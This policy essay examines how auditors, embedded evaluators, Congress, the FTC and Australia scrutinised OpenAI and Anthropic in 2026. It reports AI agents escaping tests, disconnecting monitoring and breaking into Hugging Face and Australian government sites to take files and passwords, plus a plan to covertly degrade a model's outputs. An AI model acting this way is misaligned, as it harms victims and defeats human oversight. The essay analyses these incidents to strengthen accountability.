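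The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. They led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders could not have learned this without the review, and the public still cannot judge how serious the examples were.

METR had much better access for two publications on 5 November. One reviewed the risk report's section on AI that automates research and development. The other, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models.

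| | Misalignment review, 20 October | Work on automated research, 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | The internal risk report | The private risk report, about 15 staff interviews, and data on training compute, headcount and AI use |
| Anthropic's power over the text | Could veto or redact it | Could redact non-public information |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative for its estimate |
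| Main finding | The risk was probably low, but the report was inadequate to rule out misalignment | Models were probably improving about twice as fast as before |

A METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's recent progress was about twice as fast as its progress from March 2024 to October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times the earlier rate or as high as three times.

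Better access also led to a sharper disagreement with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold for automated research.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic also worded its conclusion differently in public and in private. In public, it described a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a factor of two. Its private report gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's public wording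 matched its central estimate, so an auditor looking only for false statements would have had nothing to report.

Anthropic said it redacted the acceleration study to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers catch up. That is a sensible reason, but the redactions mean outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on the central question. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors also give the full text to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, which would let people with power over the managers read the redacted material.

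### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier AI company to admit a permanent team of outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. They would check that the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. He committed Anthropic to admitting such a team whether or not others did, and compared the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. OpenAI's Sam Altman also said he would welcome such evaluators.

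The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR, replied on 18 September with a letter listing its conditions, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). It wanted evaluators to have the same access to systems, data, tools and premises as the company's own assessors, and to be able to speak to the board, publish their results and work without fear of retaliation. It also wanted each company to admit several evaluators with different specialities and viewpoints. Dozens of people signed the letter, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The coalition's members may get work from such arrangements, but the conditions would also make it harder for a company to control that work.

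Anthropic has since put much of its offer into practice. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with others.

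OpenAI's progress is harder to judge. METR's *Updates* page lists a three-week project, published on 22 October, in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research tested how OpenAI monitors its internal AI agents. They found several new weaknesses. They had real access, but for much less time than a permanent team would have.

The blogger SE Gyges (2026) objected to the bank comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. A bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor over an unwelcome report. Gyges also considered METR too small and too close to the people it evaluates. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Anthropic announced new terms for METR a month after Gyges wrote, but they still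 rest on an agreement with the company rather than on a legal power.

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the acceleration study, though it used the company's models for free. Accenture has closer financial ties to Anthropic. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic is paying for the work directly, and Accenture is also the largest user of its coding tool, Claude Code, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Less than a month later, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. Accenture is big enough to survive losing the contract, but a harsh report could still damage a valuable business relationship.

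Anthropic acknowledges the problem and would prefer that a shared fund or a government pay auditors, but says neither source of funding exists yet. Brundage and colleagues propose protections in the meantime. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties, and people moving between audit and industry jobs would have to wait before starting. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor, and a separate body would inspect the auditors.

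A shortage of skilled people may limit auditors more than a shortage of money. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, but few people can tell whether a model is hiding its abilities, and AI companies want to hire them too. Each new auditor also creates another place from which secrets can leak. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key to publicly available models, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

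### Why a safety audit would miss the audit office

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misalignment into eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that Anthropic would probably prevent catastrophic harm from some kinds of misalignment, and that it has considered the right threats. None of the eight concerns who gets a model first, so METR could have confirmed them all even if Anthropic had given every place in a restricted release to banks.

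Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as checking claims about safety and security. They want auditors to cover misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, the theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. These categories do not include unfairness in who gets access first.

The two subjects overlap when a company has made a safety promise about resources. For example, an evaluator assigned to check safety commitments could have asked OpenAI for the records related to its 20% compute pledge.

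Embedded evaluators may also be well placed to observe other allocation decisions. Anthropic expects them to follow the decisions that govern how it builds and deploys models and to talk directly to employees. A METR evaluator might attend a meeting where managers prioritize a bank over an audit office, but would have no particular reason to record that choice.

Confidentiality is a weak reason for withholding allocation records from auditors. Anthropic cites the commercial sensitivity of compute information as a reason to show it to evaluators instead of publishing it. Brundage and colleagues list compute allocation among the information auditors should see, and METR has already examined Anthropic's data on training compute and staff numbers. A company that can show outsiders those figures could presumably also show them a list of refused applicants.

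### What an audit of priorities would need

An auditor can check whether a company follows a stated priority only if the company has written down both its rule and its decisions. Four kinds of record would provide most of the evidence an auditor needs.

| Record | What it should contain | What the auditor could test |
|---|---|---|
| Access requests | Every request, including those that arrive by email or through a salesperson, with its date and purpose | Whether some applicants skipped the queue or never reached it |
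| Refusals | The reason, the relevant criterion, who decided and who got the available places | Whether the reason fits the criterion, and whether a weaker applicant got in |
| Compute ledger | Planned and actual chip-hours for each team and purpose | Whether teams and outside users received what the company promised |
| Executive exceptions | Who asked, who approved, why, and any business ties | Whether exceptions favour investors, partners or friends |

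The refusal record has to include the successful applicants because places are limited. In the invented case, the company could truthfully give "no capacity this quarter" as its reason for turning away the audit office. An outside auditor could question that reason only by comparing the office's application with the bank's successful one.

Auditors can check compute ledgers more easily than request logs. A ledger should account for every chip-hour, so its entries should add up to the company's total capacity, which auditors can compare with bills from cloud providers. If managers took chips from a safety team, they would have to record the hours under another use or leave a gap in the total.

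An auditor can't tell from a request log alone whether emails are missing, because there is no total to check it against. The auditor would need to ask a few dozen hospitals, charities and audit offices whether they had applied, and then look for them in the log. Financial auditors do something similar when they ask suppliers what a company owes them, in case the company forgot to record a debt.

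A company's records can be unintentionally incomplete, and an outside evaluator's request for them can help expose the gap. In July, after searching about 141,000 records of model activity, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. The search had missed a set of records that revealed a fourth incident. Staff found these records in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator, which had not yet read the files. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search of 481 million records, which found nothing else as serious.

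The criteria also have to be precise enough for an auditor to tell when a company has violated them. OpenAI's factors for Daybreak include an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, and a manager could justify almost any choice on that basis. Even with precise criteria, an auditor can establish only whether the company followed them. A company with the written rule "highest bidder first" would pass an audit if it always took the highest bid, and people outside the company would still have to argue about whether the rule was good.

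This kind of audit would need fewer scarce specialists than METR's work does. Someone has to understand what the model can do, but ordinary auditors already check whether officials followed the rules when awarding grants and contracts. A national audit office would have the right skills, though it should not audit a company that is considering the office's own application for access.

A single auditor could also compare competing companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside the companies. A similar study of refusals could show whether public auditors fare badly at every company or only at one.

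### How much a sample can reveal

An auditor can check a company's refusals by reading a random sample of them. Suppose a company turned down 1,000 organisations in a year and 100 of those refusals broke its own criteria. Each randomly chosen refusal has a 90% chance of being sound, so the chance that 30 are all sound is about 0.9^30, or 4%. A random sample of 30 would therefore have about a 96% chance of including at least one breach.

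The odds are worse when breaches are rarer. The percentages below are the chance of catching at least one, using the same method.

| Share of refusals that broke the criteria | Sample of 30 | Sample of 100 | Sample of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | More than 99% | More than 99% |
| 5% | 79% | 99% | More than 99% |
| 1% | 26% | 63% | 95% |

These figures assume that the log is complete and that the auditor recognises every improper refusal in the sample. If the company never logged 80 of the 100 improper refusals, perhaps because a salesperson dealt with them by phone, the log would contain 920 refusals, of which only 20 were improper. The chance of catching at least one with a sample of 30 would fall from 96% to about half. If the log were complete but the auditor missed half of the improper refusals because the recorded reasons were vague, the chance would be 79%. The auditor would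 also find it hard to tell whether a plausible recorded reason was the real one.

The auditor should read every executive exception, because there should be few of them and a single one could matter more than 50 routine refusals.

An auditor who samples 30 refusals will probably detect a widespread problem but can only roughly estimate its extent. If one of the 30 broke the criteria, the best estimate for all refusals would be about 3%, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a fraction of 1% to about 17%.

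If the auditor found no breaches, it could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about one refusal in ten broke the criteria. Out of 1,000 refusals, the company could still have wrongly turned away more than 90 organisations. It could accurately announce in a press release that "independent auditors found no violations", so the auditor should insist on publishing the sample size and the number of breaches it could have missed.

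## What has questioning by lawmakers and regulators achieved?

A committee of the US Congress can demand records and question executives under oath, while an auditor can read only what a company agrees to show it. In 2026, members of Congress sent OpenAI and Anthropic dozens of questions, but nearly all were in letters the companies could legally ignore.

### Letters, briefings, testimony and subpoenas

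What a company risks by staying silent or giving a false answer depends on how lawmakers ask.

| | Who can use it | If the company stays silent | If it gives a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | Any member of Congress | Bad publicity | Possibly a crime, if the letter belongs to a committee's investigation |
| Voluntary briefing | Any member can ask for one | Bad publicity | The same as for a letter, but often with no transcript to prove it |
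| Sworn testimony | A committee, normally at its chair's invitation | Bad publicity, unless a subpoena backs the invitation | Perjury, with up to five years in prison |
| Subpoena | A committee, through its chair or by a vote | Contempt of Congress, with up to a year in prison | A crime, as with testimony |

The penalties are not automatic. The full House or Senate has to vote to refer a contempt case, and the Justice Department has to decide to prosecute, before anyone can go to prison. The law against unsworn false statements covers investigations authorised by a committee or another office of Congress, so it may not cover the answer to a letter that a few members sent on their own.

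The majority party in each chamber supplies the committee chairs and most of each committee's members. Chairs schedule hearings and, depending on the committee's rules, can issue subpoenas either alone or after a vote, which the majority can win. House rules let the minority call some witnesses, but only once a chair has called a hearing, and those witnesses can decline. Republicans controlled both chambers throughout 2026. House Democrats who wanted AI executives under oath therefore had to ask Speaker Mike Johnson (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). Johnson had already met privately with Sam Altman in June and described the meeting as very good and productive.

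Private briefings are easier to arrange than public hearings. In early August, Andy Ogles, the Republican chair of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, asked OpenAI for a briefing, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026). An executive may be more candid in private than on camera, but outsiders usually can't compare what the executive told lawmakers with what the company did later.

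### The House Democrats' 23 questions

In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had escaped from security tests and hacked into other companies' systems. On 10 August, 29 House Democrats led by Greg Casar and Doris Matsui wrote to OpenAI's Sam Altman about the incidents, and 22 members sent a similar letter to Anthropic, according to *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (Rozen, 2026).

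In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), members of Congress asked OpenAI to release its logs of the attack on Hugging Face and to answer 23 questions, many with several parts, within two weeks. They wanted a timeline, the names of the models, and the number of times models had reached the open internet without permission. They also asked how often in the past year a model in internal use had gone beyond what it was allowed to do, and how many of those events OpenAI had told anyone about.

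OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week late. According to *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (Constantin, 2026), the company told the members that it was building a way to shut AI systems down automatically. For much of the rest, it referred them to a conference talk, a blog post and reports by outside investigators and other companies. It did not release the logs.

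Two days later, Casar (2026) called the response "insufficient" and listed nine matters that OpenAI had left open, including both counts, the cases in which monitoring systems were reportedly disconnected, and what happened to the data and passwords the agents took. He set a new deadline of 15 September. He considered Anthropic's response no better, saying that the company also kept its logs private and did not fully answer most of the questions (Office of Rep. Casar, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026).

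Casar is not a neutral judge, since he is sponsoring a bill to pause the development of advanced AI. Some of his requests were also hard to meet. No company could honestly guarantee that such an incident would never recur, and raw logs might show criminals how to repeat the attack. But OpenAI also did not provide a count of past incidents, which would give an attacker very little help.

It's unclear how much the public learned because of the letter. OpenAI and METR both published detailed accounts of the attack on 26 August, after the members wrote and before OpenAI replied. OpenAI would probably have published something anyway, since it had given its conference talk on 6 August, four days before the letter. The letter may have made OpenAI's account more detailed. The letter's clearest result was a public list of the questions OpenAI chose not to answer.

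### Two senators and a consumer regulator

In the second week of September, two senators also sent OpenAI questions. Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation. He gave Altman until 1 October to answer 16 questions and supply documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). He wanted internal communications and the reasoning behind OpenAI leaders' decisions, Kapko reported in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (2026).

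Hawley called OpenAI "reckless" for not doing more once its staff knew that the agents were misbehaving. He relied on findings OpenAI itself had published, but complained that it had redacted important details. A company might conclude from this that publishing less is safer, which is one reason lawmakers should be able to demand records from companies that publish nothing.

Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator writing without a committee chair's powers, asked seven questions and requested answers by 24 September. One was why OpenAI had deployed GPT-6 Astra when it knew the model would be harder to monitor. Another was whether the company had ever rejected a recommendation from its Safety and Security Committee. That committee's chair had declined to discuss a similar point in 2025.

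When reporters asked about Hawley's letter and a separate request from Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen, OpenAI said it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). By early December, there seemed to be no public record of a fuller reply to Hawley or Blumenthal, or of a hearing on Hawley's investigation. OpenAI may have answered them privately.

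On 15 October, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. It wanted information about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy practices, according to Cerrudo (2026), in *FTC Demands Answers From OpenAI and Anthropic About AI Safety*. If a company refuses, the FTC can ask a federal court to order it to comply.

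| Who asked | Power to compel | What they asked for | Known response | What became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House Democrats, August | None | Logs and 23 answers from OpenAI, and similar material from Anthropic | Partial replies from both | The letters and replies, but no logs |
| Hawley, September | Some, as a chair in the majority party | 16 answers and internal documents | A statement to reporters | His letter |
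| Blumenthal, September | None | Seven answers | None | His letter |
| FTC, October | Yes, through the courts | Information on incidents, safeguards and privacy | None | The existence and general subject of the subpoenas |

The FTC will probably learn more than other regulators and lawmakers, but it will probably also publish less, because it normally keeps what companies hand over confidential during an investigation. The public may see some of it if the agency sues or settles.

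The FTC could also act on some claims about priorities, because it can pursue companies that mislead customers about something that matters to their choices. If a company advertised objective criteria for access to its restricted model, and a small hospital bought an account in order to apply, secretly favoring the company's business partners might count as deception. The October subpoenas appear to concern safety and privacy, not such claims.

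### What Altman told Congress, and what OpenAI did next

Altman has testified under oath before, so readers can compare his words with OpenAI's later positions. In May 2023, he appeared before a Senate subcommittee that Blumenthal chaired, with Hawley as its senior Republican. He supported independent audits and proposed a new federal agency that would license AI systems above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. Two years later, he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous.

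Sam Altman still opposed compulsory approvals in June 2026. People familiar with his message said he urged Congress to reject them and instead fund more testing at the Commerce Department (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*). He wanted the department to hire scientists who understood cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. His proposal would make the government better at judging models but give it no new power to stop them.

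On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists independent assessment, incident reporting, monitoring for misaligned behaviour and prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls among the proposed requirements. The proposal also included "mandatory alignment-evaluation gates before deployment", which would require developers to test whether a model behaves as intended before releasing it.

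OpenAI could say that this was a response to its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July, and that a company should change its mind when it learns from such an experience. The June and September positions may not conflict, depending on who decides whether a model has passed the test, which the published summary of the proposal leaves open. If a federal agency decides, its decision would be much the same as the approval that Altman opposed in June, but if the developer or an assessor it hires decides, the government still approves nothing.

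The earlier change is harder to explain this way. In 2023 Altman argued for licences on the grounds that more capable models would be more dangerous. By 2025 the models were far more capable, so by his own reasoning the case for a licence had become stronger. He may have come to believe that an agency would be too slow or that Chinese companies would overtake American ones. Those are respectable reasons, but they were also convenient for a company with products to release.

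Stanciuc is also sceptical of the September proposal, because companies asking for regulation usually want a particular kind. A large developer can afford assessors and compliance staff more easily than a start-up can. Supporting a law that is unlikely to pass also carries little risk, and there was little urgency in Washington, according to PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). However, Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, reported that OpenAI was the most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Its lobbying on the wording of an actual bill will be a better test, especially if the bill would delay one of OpenAI's own models.

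The oath did not bind Altman to his 2023 proposal, because the proposal was an opinion, and a witness who later changes an opinion has not lied. To get testimony they can hold a company to, lawmakers have to ask about facts. At the same hearing, Altman remarked that OpenAI would be happy for people to use its products less, since it did not have enough chips. A senator could have responded by asking who was getting the chips it had.

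### What Australia got from OpenAI

Australia obtained more specific information in September than the House Democrats had in August. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed at a press conference that an OpenAI model had broken into a website with statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The following week, OpenAI apologised and named four Australian agencies whose websites its models had accessed without permission in June, according to *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026).

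The Medicare case began when someone at OpenAI asked an internal test model to find out how much the government spent per person on skin medicines in the state of Victoria. The model couldn't find the figure, so it broke in and took internal files and login details. OpenAI said its models took no records about individual patients or crimes from any of the agencies.

OpenAI also disclosed that it had told two agencies on 10 September, a third on 18 September and the last on 24 September. It had discovered the activity in mid-August while reviewing old training runs, and it admitted that it should have given an earlier warning.

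When OpenAI replied to Casar on 31 August, it had known about the Australian incidents for about two weeks. Casar had asked how many times its models had reached the internet without permission. According to Casar, the reply acknowledged earlier activity in May and June in a footnote, without describing or counting it. The footnote may have been meant to cover the Australian incidents, but no reader could have known that. OpenAI may have had a good reason for the delay, since it may still have been working out what had happened and would reasonably want to tell the victims before it told Congress. Even so, its answer left members of Congress unaware of incidents directly relevant to their question.

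Australia's lawmakers were at most partly responsible for OpenAI's apology. The company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, was due to answer questions from a parliamentary committee on 6 October, a week after the apology. The prospect of that hearing may have encouraged OpenAI to disclose more, but Albanese's public statement probably mattered at least as much. Unlike Casar, the Australian government could also check OpenAI's account against its own systems, because its agencies were the victims.

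The episode also changed who gets help from OpenAI. The company promised Australian governments and businesses credits from its $1 billion Daybreak fund, which it had planned to offer first in the United States. It also agreed to set up a taskforce of outside local experts to propose better incident-reporting rules before the end of the year. Australian hospitals may be safer as a result, but they got priority because OpenAI's models had broken into government websites and the prime minister had complained. Hospitals in other countries could not get priority on that basis.

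### Has anyone asked about priorities?

Lawmakers seem to have very rarely asked companies why they favoured one use or user over another. In the clearest example, from July 2024, five senators, including Mark Warner and Brian Schatz, asked whether OpenAI would honour its pledge to give 20% of its computing power to safety research, according to CryptoSlate's *US lawmakers demand clarity on OpenAI safety practices in joint letter*. OpenAI had disbanded its Superalignment team two months earlier.

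Altman publicly restated the pledge in August 2024, so the letter may have had some effect. But the senators had asked for confirmation, which a company can give without keeping its promise. They would have learned more by asking how many chip-hours the safety researchers had received.

In 2026, the closest question in the House letter was whether OpenAI was using the models from the Hugging Face incident internally for other purposes, and if so, which. A full answer would have described how the company was using models that nobody outside it could get. Casar did not list this question among those OpenAI had failed to answer, but he did not report an answer either. In his question about Astra, Blumenthal asked OpenAI to justify a deployment, though on grounds of safety. The House members who watched the Mythos demonstration in May asked about federal agencies' access to the model.

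Lawmakers have also questioned the government about its part in these decisions. In August, Warner and four other Democratic senators pressed the Trump administration over its oversight of new models and its "opaque standards" for judging them, according to the Office of Sen. Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

Lawmakers understandably worried first about AI agents hacking into companies, because a rejected application causes no visible damage and the applicant may never complain. But questions about priorities are not hard to write. These three have factual answers that a committee could check.

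| Question | Records that would test the answer | An answer to distrust |
|---|---|---|
| From April to September 2026, how many banks, hospitals, audit offices and news organisations asked for your restricted model, how many did you admit, and how many did you refuse only because you had no room? | Applications, refusals and signed agreements | A description of the company's values, or a total that leaves out the refusals |
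| In each quarter since July 2023, how many chip-hours did you budget for safety research, how many did it receive, and what total do you use to calculate its share? | Quarterly budgets, records of completed computing jobs and bills from cloud providers | A percentage with no total |
| Which applicants did an executive or director ask staff to admit, and which of those had business ties to the company or to that person? | Emails, approval records and directors' declarations of interest | An assurance that the company has a policy on conflicts of interest |

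If a company objected that its answers would reveal trade secrets or put its partners at risk, a committee could take them in confidence and publish a summary, except for the answer to the first question, which requires only numbers. Staff would still need to see the underlying records to check that the numbers were accurate.

Even true answers would not settle whether the company chose well. If it had admitted 40 banks and no audit offices, it might explain that 300 banks had applied but only one audit office had. The committee could then dispute the company's reasons, which it cannot do while only the company knows the numbers.

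### What changes in January 2027

Democrats retake Congress in January and argue that AI's rapid growth demands action, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026). Their senior committee members will become chairs and could then send the August questions again, call Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei to testify, and issue subpoenas if either refused or if the logs still did not arrive.

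Lawmakers can get more out of a company when the majority party is willing to pursue it, as Nvidia's recent experience shows. House lawmakers questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang, for more than 11 hours behind closed doors at the start of December. Two days later, he testified under oath to the Senate Banking Committee and acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia's chips into China, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The committee also authorised a subpoena for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. Republicans ran that committee, so they could have done the same with the AI companies if they had wanted to.

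The new chairs could also investigate the government's role in access decisions. The Freedom of Information Act exemptions that the administration used against Protect Democracy do not allow agencies to withhold information from Congress, which in practice means its committees. A committee could therefore demand the partner lists and find out whether officials had ever removed a name. The White House might claim executive privilege, a president's power to keep some internal advice confidential, but that claim is weaker for customer lists that came from companies.

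GAO should benefit as well, because many of the senior Democrats whose requests agencies had brushed aside will be chairs.

Subpoenas will remain hard to enforce, particularly against officials. President Trump's Justice Department will decide whether to prosecute anyone for contempt, and a lawsuit to enforce a subpoena can take longer than the two years before the next congressional election. An AI company has more reason to comply than an official does, since it cannot count on the department's protection and would not want its shareholders or customers to watch it fight Congress. Trump can also veto any AI law Congress passes, and overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

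The new chairs will have to choose what to investigate. In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, a brief for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, Toh (2026) advises the government to examine systemic failures with a view to regulation. A committee following this advice could ask why OpenAI let tests continue after its own security systems had flagged suspicious activity, and how much computing power and staff time it had given to monitoring compared with training. The second question is about priorities and would not require a separate investigation.

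## When can a company's own explanation be believed?

A committee that can subpoena a company's records can compare them with an executive's answers. Nearly everyone else has to rely on a self-reported justification, which is the company's own account of why it made a choice, based on evidence only the company holds.

Suppose the company in the invented case tells the audit office that it had no room for another partner. If a place was free, that reason is false. If there was one place and the bank got it partly because it was about to sign a large contract, the reason is true but partial. A company can also find a reason after the decision. Perhaps it picked the bank because a director knew the bank's chief executive, and worked out how many savers a break-in would hurt only when a reporter called. Protecting savers is a good reason to prefer the bank, and the press officer may sincerely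 believe it was the real one.

Capacity records would expose the false reason, and the complete file on the two applications would probably reveal the motive missing from the partial one. Someone would need a document dated before the choice to show that the company found its reason afterwards. Lies are probably the least common of these problems, although critics of AI companies tend to look for them. Lying is risky because too many employees know the truth, whereas a company can leave out a motive at very little risk.

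### Cheap talk and decoupling

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and isn't bound by it, and the listener can't check it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can be informative when both sides want similar things, but gets vaguer as their interests diverge. A hospital can mostly trust an AI company that warns it about a flaw in its software, because both want the flaw repaired, but it should be warier when the company explains why another customer came first.

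A promise Anthropic made about customers' data is weak evidence of its intentions. When it released Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping all usage data for 30 days, even for businesses whose data it had promised not to keep. It said it would not train models on the data. Ben Thompson pointed out in *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, published in his technology newsletter Stratechery, that Anthropic had done nothing to guarantee this, such as storing the data with a third party. A company that meant to train on the data later could have made the same promise, although it would risk lawsuits if customers found out.

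The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations adopt the policies, departments and job titles that society expects of them, because these win approval. When the official structure gets in the way of daily work, an organisation often keeps the structure but lets the work diverge from it, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. This can happen without anyone lying, because the people who write a policy may be sincere while colleagues with different targets decide what the company does.

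OpenAI's Superalignment team looks like an example. It had prominent leaders and a publicly announced share of the company's compute, but insiders say managers routinely refused its requests for chips.

### Why did Anthropic hold back Mythos?

In April 2026, Anthropic said it was withholding Mythos Preview from the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *The Day After Mythos*, a Substack essay, says some people soon called this marketing spin and others suspected an attempt to hide a shortage of chips, though its writer was not convinced by either explanation. More than one of these explanations could be true, but each would lead an outsider to expect different things.

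| Main reason | Why it is plausible | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Mythos found thousands of serious flaws | Public release waits for safeguards, and hacking abilities stay restricted afterwards |
| Scarce compute | Mythos was expensive to run, and demand for Anthropic's products was soaring | Public release waits for chips, and the company cares little what customers do with the model |
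| Commercial advantage | Competitors can learn from a released model | The company keeps the model away from competitors |
| Publicity | A model too dangerous to sell impresses investors | The company exaggerates the danger and times its announcements for effect |

There is decent evidence for scarcity. A LessWrong forum post, *claude mythos 3 capabilities and additions*, argued that Mythos ran efficiently only on newer servers, which Anthropic and its cloud partners would probably not have in sufficient numbers until late 2026. Mythos then cost five times as much as Opus, Anthropic's next most powerful model. The post suggested that this might fall to twice as much by the end of the year, as new chips arrived. Anthropic was already charging only twice Opus's price by June, when it opened a model of this class to the public, according to *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to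 the public* (Nolan, 2026).

Anthropic also showed signs of strain in April. Fortune (2026) reported that it tested removing its coding tool from the $20 monthly plan for about 2% of new customers because usage had "changed fundamentally". In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), a Bloomberg interview, Amodei said the company had planned for compute to grow tenfold in a year, but revenue had more than tripled in one quarter. He denied that Anthropic had bought too little compute by any reasonable standard. He said a company with enough demand could always get more, but "It might just take a month or two"; the public waited nine weeks.

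According to Adepu's *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns*, OpenAI reportedly told investors that limited compute was the real cause of the delay. This is weak evidence, since OpenAI competes with Anthropic for investors and would have wanted them to believe the claim whether or not it was true.

A shortage of chips doesn't explain how Anthropic restricted access to Mythos. If chips were the only constraint, Anthropic could have sold the model to anyone at a very high price or capped each customer's use. Instead, it limited its partners to cybersecurity work. Since the public release in June, it has blocked the public's hacking requests and kept a version without those blocks for vetted users.

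The safeguards saved some compute, because Fable 5 passed blocked requests to an Opus model that was cheaper to run. The saving was probably small, since Anthropic said at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable. The safeguards also annoyed paying customers. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch, which meant blocking some legitimate scientific and security work.

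The timing of the release is harder to explain on safety grounds. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards that it and, as far as it knew, all other developers had "yet to develop". It released Fable 5 one week later. Penn told Nolan that the company was now "more confident" in its guardrails. Both statements may be true. In the June post, Anthropic called for safeguards that were both strong and precise, and it may have settled for strong ones that blocked too much. But no public information shows what changed that week.

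Three days after the launch, the US government issued the order that took Fable 5 offline. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around its safeguards. It said the demonstration it reviewed showed only a few minor flaws that were already known.

Thompson makes the best case for commercial advantage as a motive. Competitors, mostly Chinese, can train cheaper models on the outputs of a released one, a practice called distillation, so a developer's lead tends to disappear soon after release. Fable's safeguards also reroute requests that look like distillation. At launch, Anthropic planned to go further by secretly making Fable worse at helping anyone build a frontier language model. It estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic and said the aim was to avoid speeding up developers with weaker safeguards. After criticism, it agreed to send such requests to Opus openly.

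However, a company trying to keep Mythos from competitors probably wouldn't have given it to Google in April. Google owns part of Anthropic and was allowed to use Mythos only for security work, but its engineers still got a close look at a rival's best model.

The publicity did Anthropic no harm. *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune three days after the announcement, suggested that withholding the model "could pay off in the long run" for a company preparing to sell shares. The general release came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed for the offering. But the public first heard of the model in March through a data leak, so Anthropic did not choose when the story began. Outside security firms also confirmed that most of the flaws they checked were real, so the danger was not invented.

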